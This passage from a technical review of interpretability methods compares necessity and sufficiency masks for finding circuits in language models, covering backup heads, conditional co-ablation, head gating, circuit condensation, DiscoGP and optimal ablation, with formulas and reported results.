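Here $\lambda=1$ is the intact model, $\lambda=0$ removes the core's preference for either answer, and $\lambda=-1$ reverses it. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of those, the slope was negative, meaning the component worked against the core. These proportions may not hold for the whole model, because the researchers selected components whose weights were linked to words for truth or falsity. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the Mary-and-John task fitted a line, all with negative slopes.

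Backups are still possible, because a dormant backup is a special case of the same formula. If $\text{own}_r=2$ and $\gamma_r=-2$, the component contributes nothing in the intact model and 2 once the core's preference is gone. A necessity mask then has to remove it as well as the core. If $\text{own}_r=0$, losing the core's preference only ends the component's opposition, so removing the component too would do no further damage. Whether the mask has to remove the component therefore depends more on the size of $\text{own}_r$ than on whether the component opposed the core beforehand.

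Components often oppose each other even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, layers partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this pattern can't explain its backup heads.

### Gradients for a primary component and its backup

A small calculation shows when training can find a dormant backup. Let $z_P$ and $z_B$ be the mask values of a primary component and its backup, and let $r$ be the share of the score that the backup restores when the primary is gone. Suppose the score is

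$$F = z_P + r\,(1-z_P)\,z_B$$

The intact model has $z_P=z_B=1$ and scores 1. The slopes of the score are

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_P}=1-r\,z_B, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_B}=r\,(1-z_P)$$

In the intact model, the backup's slope is zero and removing it alone changes nothing, so neither gradients nor single ablations can distinguish it from an irrelevant component. The primary also looks unimportant because its slope is only 0.05 when $r=0.95$, even though removing both components would destroy the behaviour.

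A necessity mask can still identify the pair because training changes both values together, and lowering either $z_P$ or $z_B$ increases the slope for the other component. At first, however, the only gain comes from the 5% that the backup fails to restore. If the penalty $\lambda$ for removing a component is 0.02, closing the primary's switch reduces the loss from the start, and the backup's switch begins to close once $z_P$ is below about 0.98. If the penalty is 0.1, neither switch moves and the loss stays at 1.0, although removing both components would reduce it to 0.2.

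Starting with a low penalty and raising it later, as Li, Davies and Nadeau did for toxicity in GPT-2, should therefore help find backups. If the backup is perfect ($r=1$), both slopes are zero, so a low penalty isn't enough. Training then needs another way to close the primary's switch, such as random gates or starting with the primary removed.

The formula assumes that the backup responds in proportion to the primary's switch. If the backup responds only when the primary is almost fully off, its slope stays at zero for longer. The scale used by Ahmad and colleagues matches a mask that uses corrupted-prompt values, with a mask value of $z$ corresponding to $\lambda=2z-1$. Lines fitted at three points on that scale predicted the response at values in between fairly well, which suggests that a backup's slope can start to grow as soon as the primary starts to be switched off.

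As before, the sufficiency objective gives no reason to keep the backup alongside the primary. Worse, training could reach a mask that keeps only the backup. Restoring the primary would then improve the score by 0.05, and a penalty of 0.1 would prevent this. The mask would reach 95% of the intact model's score using a component that contributes nothing in the intact model.

A sufficiency test reveals little about backups, as the hand-built circuits for GPT-2 show. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a smaller one that left out the backups and the two heads that lower the right name's logit. The smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the larger one differed by 0.46. The omission became clear only when they removed the same heads from the smaller circuit and the full model, and the full model did much better. Even the 26-head circuit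 failed this test for some sets of heads found by a targeted search, with gaps of up to 3.09 compared with the full model's original logit difference of 3.56, so it may lack other backups.

These researchers used measurements to choose which components to remove, and none of them trained a mask to look for backups. The closest evidence from trained masks comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that removing Edge Pruning circuits trained for necessity did slightly more damage than removing those trained for sufficiency. Backups could explain the difference, but so could other edges.

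A necessity mask may also leave a backup in place because removing it could damage predictions unrelated to the task. Rushing and Nanda found that GPT-2's backup heads themselves move names on other text.

### Conditional Co-Ablation

If a backup is invisible in the intact model, researchers can remove the primary first and then measure the other components. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, do this with a method called CoAx, which ranks heads and trains nothing. The researcher supplies a set $S$ of primary components. For every other component $u$, CoAx computes

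$$\text{score}(u) = E\big(\ell_S-\ell_{S\cup\{u\}}\big) - E\big(\ell_\varnothing-\ell_{\{u\}}\big)$$

where $\ell_M$ is the model's logits after the removal of $M$. The first term is the effect of removing $u$ when the primaries are already gone, and the second is its effect in the intact model. A component that matters equally in both cases scores zero, and a dormant backup scores well above zero.

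$E$ measures the size of a change $v$ in the logits:

$$E(v)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y p(y)\,(v_y-\bar v)^2\Big], \qquad \bar v=\sum_y p(y)\,v_y$$

where $p$ is the intact model's prediction. This is the variance of the change across tokens, with likely tokens counting for more. Adding the same amount to every logit gives zero, as it should, because it doesn't alter the prediction. The score doesn't need to know the right answer.

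The change in a component's effect includes its interactions with each primary, with each pair of primaries and with larger groups. CoAx measures them all together with two runs per component, instead of testing each combination separately.

Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small and checked whether CoAx ranked the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues identified above the other 133 heads. In the table, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would give 0.5.

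| State of the model | Score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Single ablation | 0.603 |
| Intact | Attribution patching | 0.650 |
| Intact | Edge attribution patching, integrated gradients | 0.581 |
| Intact | AtP*, a corrected form of attribution patching | 0.665 |
| Primaries removed | Gradient | 0.767 |
| Primaries removed | Size of ablation effect | 0.758 |
| Both states compared | CoAx | 0.941 |

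The result depends on which heads the researchers remove first. Removing other sets of three heads at similar depths did similar damage, but the AUC fell to 0.40. Holding the normalisation scale fixed raised the AUC to 0.983, so normalisation doesn't explain the result.

However, the test favours methods like CoAx, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers and seeing which heads took over. Gong and colleagues found that a score close to that procedure did even better, at 0.971, although it requires knowing the two names. Together, the backups already contributed 0.57 to the logit difference before the name movers were removed, and 1.68 afterwards. A score based on which heads are active together reached 0.93 without measuring the effect of a removal.

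Preventing the repair gives better evidence. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. When Gong and colleagues also held the eight documented backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond, the difference fell by a further 0.57. Doing the same to CoAx's top eight heads lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads. Wang and colleagues' list of backups may therefore be missing some heads that take part in the repair.

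Gong and colleagues also measured how differently a circuit and the full model respond when the name movers are removed. For a circuit without backups, the gap was 0.47. Adding CoAx's top eight heads reduced it to 0.24, below the 0.30 for the circuit with the documented backups. But instead adding the heads with the largest effects after the removal, without subtracting their effects in the intact model, reduced it to 0.18. A necessity mask is closer to this second ranking, because it has to include the components that keep the behaviour going, whether or not they were already important.

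Evidence from other settings is weaker. CoAx scores correlated positively with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests across four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues also used CoAx to complete circuits of induction heads in eight other models. The heads selected this way did better than random heads in all eight models, but better than the next-strongest induction heads in only five.

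### Searching again after a removal

Another way to look for backups is to remove a circuit and repeat the search that found it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* did this in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. The models completed sentences such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for a thing or an event. The researchers ranked edges with a gradient-based method and kept the top ones until they restored 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. That took 1.74% of the edges in Qwen and 7% to 13% in the others.

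Removing only the top 20 edges largely destroyed the behaviour, while removing other groups of 20 did much less damage. The researchers then searched again, once without the top 20 edges and once without the whole circuit, and found no strong backup circuit in either case.

The second search can detect backups that a ranking of the intact model could miss, because a backup that has become active can have a measurable effect. A negative result is therefore some evidence that these models have no separate route for the task, but only weak evidence that individual components have no backups. In the earlier R, P, B example, removing R destroys the behaviour, so a new search would find nothing even though B can replace P.

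Something similar may have happened here. The first MLP block and the edge from the input into it ranked among the most important parts of the circuit, and the block seems to prepare information that later components use. If that edge is among those removed, a later backup could lack the input it needs. A better test for such backups would be to remove one later component at a time and repeat the search after each removal.

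The repeated search also used gradients, so it could have missed two backup routes that were interchangeable with each other.

### Necessary and sufficient sets for single predictions

*Through the Looking Glass* (September 2026) measured necessary and sufficient sets for one prediction at a time. Its main model uses the GPT-2 small architecture and has 46,080 components, each a single MLP neuron or attention head channel. The study ranked components by how much each added to the predicted token's logit, then searched for sets by setting components to zero rather than by training masks.

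At the median, 53 components accounted for 90% of the net contribution to the logit. Removing the top 13 changed the prediction, while removing random groups rarely did. To test sufficiency, the search kept a small set of components at the position of the prediction and removed all the others there. The median set that still produced the same token had eight components, whereas eight random components never produced it in 115 predictions. Across twelve models from other developers, the sufficient sets had between two and 16 components.

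The necessary set is the shortest run of components from the top of the ranking whose removal changes the prediction. A smaller set might also change it, since some of the 13 components may be unnecessary and removing a lower-ranked one might have a larger effect. A necessity mask could choose any combination of components, regardless of rank.

The study also found evidence of self-repair. Removing the top 4, 16 or 64 components lowered the logit by only 42% to 50% of what their contributions predicted. Some of this shortfall probably comes from normalisation, because the measurement uses the raw logit of one token. The study therefore recommends measuring the gap between that token's logit and its closest rival's, though rescaling can change this gap too.

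For some predictions, the answer stayed the same however many top-ranked components the search removed. Dormant backups could be the reason, because a ranking based on the intact model places them too low for the search to reach. Or the answer may not depend on any component at the searched position. In 12% of the predictions sampled for the study's sufficiency test, the model gave the same token even with every component there removed. A necessity mask could find dormant backups, but if the answer doesn't depend on that position, the mask would have to remove components at other positions.

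Many predictions also have more than one sufficient set. The search normally starts from the necessary set, which worked on 89% of predictions, but starting from random components worked on 85%. The two resulting sets shared 31% of their combined members on average, and none in a fifth of cases. When the sets share nothing, a sufficiency mask could return either one, while a necessity mask would normally have to remove at least one component from each.

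## Can one mask establish both sufficiency and necessity?

The two objectives tend to select different components, but a single set can be both sufficient and a cut, as {R, P} is in the R, P and B example. With a threshold of 2.0, {R, B} also passes both tests, because it scores 3.0 alone and P has no effect without R. So passing both tests doesn't show that a circuit is unique or that the network needs every member of it.

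Passing both tests does limit the alternatives. Unless components interfere with each other, any two circuits that pass both must overlap, because otherwise removing one would leave the other intact and able to produce the behavior. The overlap can be as small as one component, as it is here.

Researchers have tried to establish both sufficiency and necessity by inferring necessity from a mask trained for sufficiency, removing a finished circuit from the model, or training one mask for both.

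### Inferring necessity from survival

If training pushes a mask to drop attention heads and one head survives, it is tempting to conclude that the model needs that head. *Causal Head Gating*, from May 2025, makes this inference. The method gives each head a gate between 0 and 1 that scales its output, and trains the gates on ordinary next-token prediction. It needs no corrupted prompts, so it also works on material such as maths problems, where matched pairs of prompts are hard to write. The loss is

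$$L(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_i \sigma^{-1}(G_i)$$

where $y$ is the target text and $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the sigmoid function, clipped so that the first term stays dominant. A positive $\lambda$ pushes the gates towards 1, and a negative $\lambda$ pushes them towards 0.

Without the second term, a gate near 1 would be ambiguous. The head might help with the task, or it might make no difference, in which case training has no reason to move its gate. The method therefore trains the gates three times:

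1. With $\lambda=0$, to get a set of starting gates.
2. From those gates with a positive $\lambda$, which gives $G^+$.
3. From the same gates with a negative $\lambda$, which gives $G^-$.

The last two fits start from the same point, so a difference between them should come from $\lambda$ and not from two unrelated solutions. Comparing them gives each head three scores.

| Label | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
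|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | low | low | $1-G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+(1-G^-)$ |

The paper's main text gives the last score as $G^-(1-G^+)$, which must be a slip. That score would be high for a head that stayed on under pressure to remove it and switched off under pressure to keep it.

The researchers describe heads that stay on in $G^-$ as likely to be necessary. But both fits minimise the same prediction loss and so preserve the behaviour, which makes $G^-$ a sufficiency mask with soft gates. In the R, P and B example, $G^+$ would open all three gates, while $G^-$ would keep R and P and close B, so R and P would count as facilitating and B as irrelevant. If P and B were equally good, a different starting point could swap their labels, although the network can do without either one. A head that stays on in $G^-$ is therefore necessary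 when the other gates stay roughly where that mask left them.

To check the labels, the researchers started from the gates in $G^+$ and progressively switched off heads in order of score. Predictions got worse as they removed facilitating heads, barely changed as they removed irrelevant ones, and improved as they removed interfering ones. This confirms that the scores predict the effect of ablation, but progressive removal tests groups of heads rather than single heads, so removing R and then P would destroy the behaviour whether or not P had a backup.

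### Ten seeds, ten sets of heads

The paper's repeated runs are better evidence on necessity. The researchers fitted the gates on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using ten random seeds for each of three datasets. The table gives the range across models for the share of heads with a facilitation score of at least 0.5.

| Task | Facilitating in all ten seeds | Facilitating in at least one seed |
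|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
| Maths | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

On syntax, about 26% of heads facilitate in a typical fit. If each seed picked 26% of the heads at random, about 95% would facilitate at least once and almost none would every time. The actual selection is less arbitrary, since around 30% of heads never facilitate and a small core always does. Still, most heads that look necessary in one fit don't look necessary in another.

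These figures also suggest a limit on the number of essential heads. If no heads interfered, an essential head would belong to every sufficient set, so it should facilitate in all ten seeds. For syntax, that would leave at most about 1% of heads. This limit is rough because more than half of the heads interfered with the syntax task in at least one seed. A head that facilitates in every seed is also not necessarily essential, since the mask could keep it over a slightly weaker backup all ten times.

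Interference was even less stable. On syntax, at most 0.2% of heads interfered in every seed, so whether a head helps or harms depends on which other heads are on. The researchers conclude that the models contain several sparse circuits that are sufficient for a task and overlap little. They recommend fitting the gates more than once.

They had to allow for this variation when they compared their scores with activation patching, which had identified heads that restore the right answer on a corrupted prompt. One of these heads could look irrelevant in one fit and facilitating in the next, so the researchers took each head's highest score across 10 or 20 fits. The heads from patching scored higher than the others. But a head's highest score indicates whether it belongs to any sufficient circuit, and a head can belong to one without being necessary to the model.

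For a narrower question, the researchers changed the objective. They wanted to know whether a model uses different heads to follow an instruction and to work out a task from examples. Their contrastive version trains one set of gates on

$$L_{\text{contrastive}} = L_{\text{retain}} - L_{\text{forget}}$$

where each term is the earlier loss on one prompt format. By the definitions used here this is a necessity mask, with the retained format in the role of $L_{\text{other}}$. As printed, though, the two terms contain the same penalty on the gates, so the penalties cancel and nothing keeps the number of removed heads small.

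The test used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and six word tasks, such as giving antonyms or capitals. The researchers trained the gates to forget one format, either instructions or examples, on five tasks, then tested the sixth. Performance on the forgotten format collapsed. Performance with instructions held up on three of the six tasks when examples were forgotten, and performance with examples held up on four when instructions were forgotten. For turning singulars into plurals, forgetting instructions lowered accuracy with examples only from 98% to 92%, but forgetting examples lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. So for some tasks there is a cut that disables one format and mostly preserves the other, though the cut may be large.

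### Removing the finished circuit

A more direct check is to take a finished circuit out of the model and see whether the behaviour survives. *Circuit Condensation*, from August 2026, does this for four behaviours in eight models. It selects edges by a gradient-based ranking instead of a trained mask, and trains the model to work with the edges that remain. Starting with every edge open, each round has four steps:

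1. Rank the remaining edges by their estimated effect.
2. Close the weakest 30%, so that they carry values from the corrupted prompt.
3. Train a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, until the pruned model's predictions match those of the original model.
4. Keep the result only if accuracy stays within 0.05 of the full graph's and perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise go back and try a smaller cut.

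Both the pruned model and the adapted model with all its edges open must meet the accuracy condition. In 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, the resulting circuits were smaller than those from a gradient-based search of the unmodified model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. A variant that trained edge gates and the adapter together, which is closer to a learned mask, did worse. In 20 of the 32 combinations, it found no circuit that preserved both the task and the model's general ability.

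The removal test leaves the rest of the adapted model running and closes only the circuit. The table gives median accuracies.

| Task | Intact | Circuit removed | As many random edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Repeated sequences | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Python docstrings | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Guessing between the two names would give 0.50, so removing the circuit destroyed the Mary-and-John behaviour. For agreement, guessing between two verb forms would also give 0.50, yet accuracy fell to 0.22. The replacement values probably explain the difference. The other verb form is correct in the corrupted agreement prompt, so closing an edge also inserts evidence for the wrong answer. The corrupted Mary-and-John prompt introduces a third name and favours neither of the original two.

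Random edges are an easy comparison for a small circuit, because the graphs have between 2,041 and 43,993 edges and a handful chosen at random will rarely include an important one. The removal test also does not detect unnecessary edges in the circuit.

*Circuit Condensation* tests separately for unnecessary edges. Nineteen of the circuits had no more than 13 edges, few enough to test every subset. Eleven of these were exactly minimal, meaning no smaller subset kept accuracy within the tolerance. Of the other eight, seven had one to three unnecessary edges, and the eighth had 12 edges when three were enough. Removing edges one at a time gave similar results. In circuits of up to eight edges, the median share of edges whose removal lowered accuracy by at least 0.05 was 100%, but in the largest docstring circuit, removing any single edge lowered accuracy by less than that.

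Exact minimality shows that a circuit fails if any one of its edges is removed while everything outside the circuit is closed. The circuit {R, P} is exactly minimal at a threshold of 2.0, but the network can still do without P. For these small circuits, enumeration shows that the sufficient set has no spare edges, and the removal test shows whether the set is a cut, but neither shows that the open model needs each edge.

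The edges also depend on one another. Across 48 runs, the study removed every possible pair of edges, and each circuit had at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of the two separate effects. The median edge had about seven of these interactions, none of which would appear in a list of single-edge effects.

### A cut in the retrained model

These results describe the adapted model, and retraining may have created the necessity that the removal test detects. The adapter learns to do the task through the kept edges while every closed edge carries misleading values. The model also has to stay accurate with all its edges open, but it can do that through the kept edges alone, so training doesn't reward it for preserving a backup route. If a backup stops working during retraining, the circuit becomes a cut in the adapted model even though it wasn't one in the original.

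The adapted models stay close to the originals in some respects. With only the circuit active, they choose the same answer as the originals on a median 96.5% of test examples. The circuits' edges also rank highly in the original models, typically all within the top 13%. But retraining on the Mary-and-John task changed how the model spreads that task over its edges. After retraining, the same search found a circuit for the task 16 times smaller than in the original model, while circuits for the other three tasks stayed the same size.

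More direct evidence comes from GPT-2 small, where some heads send later heads a signal about which name to avoid. The study swapped this signal through the same edges in different versions of the model. The answer changed as predicted in 93.0% of cases in the condensed circuit but only 64.5% in the unmodified model. The chosen edges therefore affect the answer in the unmodified model, but have less control over it than in the condensed circuit.

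The condensed GPT-2 circuit has 24 heads, including all three name movers and five of the eight backups that Wang and colleagues documented. The other three backups may have stopped working during retraining, or they may depend on edges in the circuit. Removing the circuit's edges from the original model would show whether those edges already formed a cut before retraining.

### One loss for both properties

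Elhelo, Globerson and Geva left the model unchanged and included both sufficiency and necessity in the training objective. To combine the objectives for Edge Pruning, Chen and colleagues instead trained two masks separately and averaged them. Elhelo and colleagues adapted the method behind knowledge-critical subnetworks to find out whether a model stores a fact once or separately for each kind of question. For example, a model might answer "What is the capital of France?" with one set of components and a multiple-choice version with another.

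For each fact $f$ and question format $t$, they trained a mask that selects a set $S$ of attention heads and MLP neurons. The loss uses four probabilities of the right answer:

- $p$ comes from the intact model on the original prompt.
- $p_{-S}$ comes from the same prompt with the outputs of $S$ set to zero.
- $q$ comes from a corrupted prompt in which placeholder text such as "xx" replaces "France".
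- $q_{+S}$ comes from the corrupted prompt with the outputs of $S$ restored to their values on the original prompt.

The total loss is $L_{\text{nec}} + L_{\text{suff}} + L_{\text{spec}} + \beta L_{\text{spar}}$, with $\beta=10$ in most experiments. The necessity and sufficiency terms are

$$L_{\text{nec}} = \big(p_{-S}(f,t)-\tau\big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{suff}} = \big(q_{+S}(f,t)-p(f,t)\big)^2$$

Here $\tau$ is the chance level, which is 0 for open answers, 0.25 for four options and 0.5 for two. For questions with fixed options, the necessity term also pushes the combined probability of the wrong answers towards $1-\tau$.

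The specificity term covers other facts in the same format and the same fact in other formats. For any such pair $(f',t')$, let

$$d(f',t') = \big(p_{-S}(f',t')-p(f',t')\big)^2 + \big(q_{+S}(f',t')-q(f',t')\big)^2$$

The first part penalises removals that change the answer to another question. The second penalises restorations that bring another answer back. The full term is then

$$L_{\text{spec}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{f'\ne f} d(f',t) + \sum_{t'\ne t} d(f,t')$$

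Finally, $L_{\text{spar}}$ is the fraction of all heads that are in $S$ plus the fraction of all neurons that are in $S$. There are about a hundred times more neurons than heads, so neurons would dominate a single combined count.

The masks were trained on five phrasings of each question and tested on two others. Finding the masks for one fact took about five hours on a single graphics processor. The table gives results for the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, which Elhelo and colleagues present as representative, and for languages and capitals in the larger Gemma-2-27B. Each range covers the different question formats.

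| Measure | OLMo-2-7B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost on the target after removal | 29–89% | 10–93% |
| Change on other facts or formats after removal | at most 8% | at most 2% |
| Lost accuracy recovered by restoration | 69–102% | 49–100% |

A recovery above 100% means the restored model did slightly better than the intact one. Restoring the set for one type of question mostly did not recover accuracy on other types. The one exception was in Gemma, where restoring the set for fill-in-the-blank questions also recovered 45% of the lost accuracy on open questions.

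The specificity is impressive, but the lower ends of the ranges for necessity are weak, since a loss of 29% leaves most answers right. This is partly because the smallest losses were usually on a two-option format that asks for the wrong answer, where guessing still succeeds half the time. Elhelo and colleagues also point out that protecting other questions can prevent a mask from fully suppressing its target, in which case $S$ contributes to the behaviour but is not a cut for it.

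Even a large drop in accuracy shows that a set is necessary only for the way of answering that was tested. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the sets for facts about which country a landmark is in reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered at once, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned step by step first, apparently because it could reach the fact by another route. Removing the set for a different format had the opposite pattern, reducing accuracy by at most 8% for immediate answers but by 11% to 31% with reasoning.

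### How much the disjoint sets prove

For each fact, Elhelo and colleagues trained the masks for different formats one after another and barred each mask from using components that earlier ones had selected. The sets therefore could not overlap. The experiment showed that such separate sets exist and still pass the tests.

The researchers then trained the masks again without this restriction. The new sets worked about as well as before. For the same fact in two formats, they shared on average only 5% of their combined neurons and 0.6% of their combined heads. Random selections from the same layers shared 0.4% of neurons and almost no heads. The restriction did not cause most of the separation.

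Low overlap is still poor evidence that the formats use separate stores. The specificity term discourages a mask from selecting anything that another format relies on, so it reduces overlap even without the restriction. Redundancy could also produce low overlap, as it may have done for Bayazit and colleagues, whose masks for the same facts shared only 3–4% of their weights. Weights and neurons aren't directly comparable, but a similar baseline is missing here, namely the overlap between two masks for the same fact in the same format. If those masks also shared about 5% of their neurons, the low overlap between formats couldn't be attributed to the difference in format.

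Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not count how many interchangeable sets a fact has. They suggest repeating the search within one format, each time excluding the components already found.

The specificity tests support the conclusion better than the overlap does. Removing the components the mask selected did not greatly hurt answers about the same fact in other formats, as it should have if all formats drew equally on one store of the fact. It also did not greatly hurt answers about other facts in the same format, as it should have if the mask had found machinery for that format in general. The model must therefore rely on these components more for one question than for related ones.

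### Restoration is easier than isolation

The sufficiency term in this objective rewards restoration, which is a more lenient test than isolation, as the "Nobel Peace Prize" example showed. In the R, P and B example, R alone would pass both of the tests that Elhelo and colleagues used, although it scores zero in isolation. Training a mask on removal and restoration therefore doesn't reward including P or B, and the sparsity term penalizes including them, so the mask may contain only the last bottleneck before the answer. The specificity term excludes a bottleneck that other questions share, but not one used only for this question.

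The corruption also leaves much of the question intact. "What is the capital of xx?" still indicates that the answer is a capital, so the restored components have to supply only the identity of the country or its capital. All the components that interpret the question can stay outside $S$ and function normally. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that a set that restores the answer may not encode the whole fact.

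The two terms also use different replacement values. Removal sets components to zero, while restoration leaves the other components at their values from the corrupted prompt. The exact correspondence between sufficient sets and cuts therefore doesn't apply to this pair of tests.

### DiscoGP trains on the circuit and its complement

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, trained one mask for sufficiency in isolation and for necessity. Their method, DiscoGP, learns switches for the individual weights and the edges of GPT-2 small together, with zero as the replacement value. If $z$ is the mask, then $1-z$ is its complement, which switches the circuit off and everything else on. The two main terms are

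$$L_{\text{faith}} = -\sum_x \log p_z(\hat y\mid x), \qquad L_{\text{complete}} = -\sum_x\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac1K \log p_{1-z}(y_k\mid x)$$

where $\hat y$ is the full model's answer and $y_1,\dots,y_K$ are the possible answers. The first term rewards the circuit for giving the full model's answer on its own. The second is lowest when the rest of the model gives every possible answer the same probability. A third term penalises the share of weights and edges that the mask keeps.

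Completeness is therefore part of the training objective as well as a measurement made afterwards. Yu and colleagues measure both properties as accuracy, so a good circuit has high accuracy on its own, and the rest of the model has accuracy near chance without it. The table compares DiscoGP with a mask over weights only and with ACDC, which doesn't train for completeness.

| Task | Method | Circuit alone | Rest of the model |
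|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | DiscoGP | 100% | 49.2% |
| | Weights only | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| | ACDC | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| Pronoun agreement | DiscoGP | 98.0% | 26.0% |
| | Weights only | 96.5% | 39.0% |
| | ACDC | 85.2% | 54.6% |
| Factual questions | DiscoGP | 98.5% | 0.3% |
| | Weights only | 98.2% | 0.7% |
| | ACDC | 0.1% | 5.0% |

In isolation, DiscoGP's Mary-and-John circuit made no errors on the test set with only 1.8% of the weights and 2.0% of the edges. The comparison with ACDC is harsh on ACDC, which chose its edges using corrupted-prompt values but was then tested with zeros instead. Yu and colleagues argue that zeros are the fairer test. On this task, the signals on the edges had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between the clean and corrupted prompts, so an edge that carries the corrupted value may still pass on most of the original information.

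The completeness results are harder to interpret. On the Mary-and-John task, the rest of the model fell to chance without the circuit for all three methods, including ACDC, whose circuit also failed on its own. Replacing parts of the model with zeros easily destroys this behaviour, so a low score for the remainder doesn't show that the circuit contained the mechanism.

On pronoun agreement, the rest of the model was right only 26% of the time. Guessing between the two pronouns would give about 50%, and training aimed to make them equally probable. The rest of the model may have defaulted to whichever pronoun was less often correct, or it may still have distinguished the sentences but assigned the wrong pronoun a higher probability. Accuracy alone can't show which happened.

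DiscoGP's loss also has no term for other behaviours, so $L_{\text{complete}}$ could reward a circuit whose removal breaks the model in general. Elhelo and colleagues guard against this with a specificity term, but they test sufficiency only by restoration, which is less strict than DiscoGP's test. Adding their specificity term to DiscoGP's loss would keep the stricter test and protect other behaviours.

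It is also unclear how much the completeness term contributes, because Yu and colleagues report no run without it and don't give its weight $\lambda_c$ in the total loss.

In principle, the term should help when a model has separate routes to an answer. Suppose P and B were two complete routes with no shared reader. A sufficiency mask would keep one, but the other would preserve the behaviour in the complement, so a mask trained on both terms would have to include both routes. If the routes share a component such as R, the mask can satisfy both terms with R and either route. DiscoGP circuits vary in much this way. On the Mary-and-John task, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two circuits from different random seeds that both reached 100% accuracy but shared only 18.5% of their combined members.

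## When does a mask's result come from the method and not from the model?

A trained mask can satisfy its objective without revealing how the model works. This can happen in three ways, and each needs a different control. The replacement values may distort what the remaining components compute, training the mask may assemble a mechanism that the model never used, or the selected components may matter for every task.

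### Damage from the replacement value

Ablation can delete information that later components need, or insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The objective for a necessity mask rewards a higher loss on the target behaviour, whichever effect causes it.

Suppose a model must identify which of three sports an athlete plays, and it gives the right answer a probability of 90%. Component A supplies information that no other component has, and deleting that information lowers the probability to 33%. Component B only repeats what other components supply, so the model can do without it. But B's value from the corrupted prompt strongly favours another sport, and inserting that value lowers the probability to 5%. Removing A therefore raises the loss, $-\log p$, from 0.1 to 1.1, while removing B raises it to 3.0. A necessity mask that can remove only one component will remove B.

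*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports a real case in a published circuit for this same task in Pythia-2.8B. When the researchers replaced all the activations that the test covers with their means, the model was right about 33% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When they instead used values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%. Deleting the athlete's identity should reduce accuracy only to chance, so the values from the other prompt must have supplied a wrong answer.

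Elhelo and colleagues trained a mask towards chance-level performance, but this doesn't rule out spoofing, because a false signal of the right strength can also bring performance down to chance.

Spoofing also affects sufficiency masks. A mask may keep a component only because its replacement value would pass false information to the other components, which makes the circuit larger than the behaviour requires.

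### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's remedy is the fitted constant, which they call optimal ablation. For a component $i$, the constant is

$$a_i^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{i\leftarrow a}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $p_{i\leftarrow a}$ is the model's prediction when component $i$ outputs $a$ on every prompt. The component's importance is the divergence that remains with the best constant.

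Replacing a component's output with the best constant does no more damage than replacing it with zero, the mean or the component's output on a randomly chosen prompt. Zero and the mean are themselves constants. The component's output on a random prompt is a different constant each time, and the best constant does no more damage than these do on average. Each of these replacements deletes all the information the component's output carried about the current prompt, so any damage beyond that of the best constant must come from spoofing.

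Li and Janson measured the damage from removing single heads and MLP blocks on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the table gives the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from each of the other methods. It also shows how closely each method's ranking of components matches the ranking from corrupted prompts.

| Replacement value | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with corrupted-prompt values |
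|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Value from the corrupted prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Fitted constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, almost nine-tenths of the damage from zeros came from spoofing. If zeros insert stronger false signals than means do, a necessity mask needs to remove fewer edges when it uses zeros. This may partly explain why the toxicity masks in *Circuit Breaking* removed 12 edges with zeros but 84 with means.

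Corrupted-prompt values did much better. They come from a sentence that shares most of its words with the original, so they conflict less with what the other components contain. But the proof above doesn't cover them, because they depend on the current prompt.

For circuits, Li and Janson fitted one constant per component and used it for all of that component's ablated edges. The best constants depend on which edges the circuit keeps, so ACDC would have to refit them for every circuit it considers. Mask learning avoids this by training the constants and the mask together, as Li and Janson did with their own method, Uniform Gradient Sampling. It learns a probability $\theta$ of keeping each edge. With probability $\theta(1-\theta)$ it draws a mask value between 0 and 1, and otherwise sets the value to exactly 0 or 1. Only the values in between provide gradients, so training concentrates on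 edges whose place in the circuit is uncertain.

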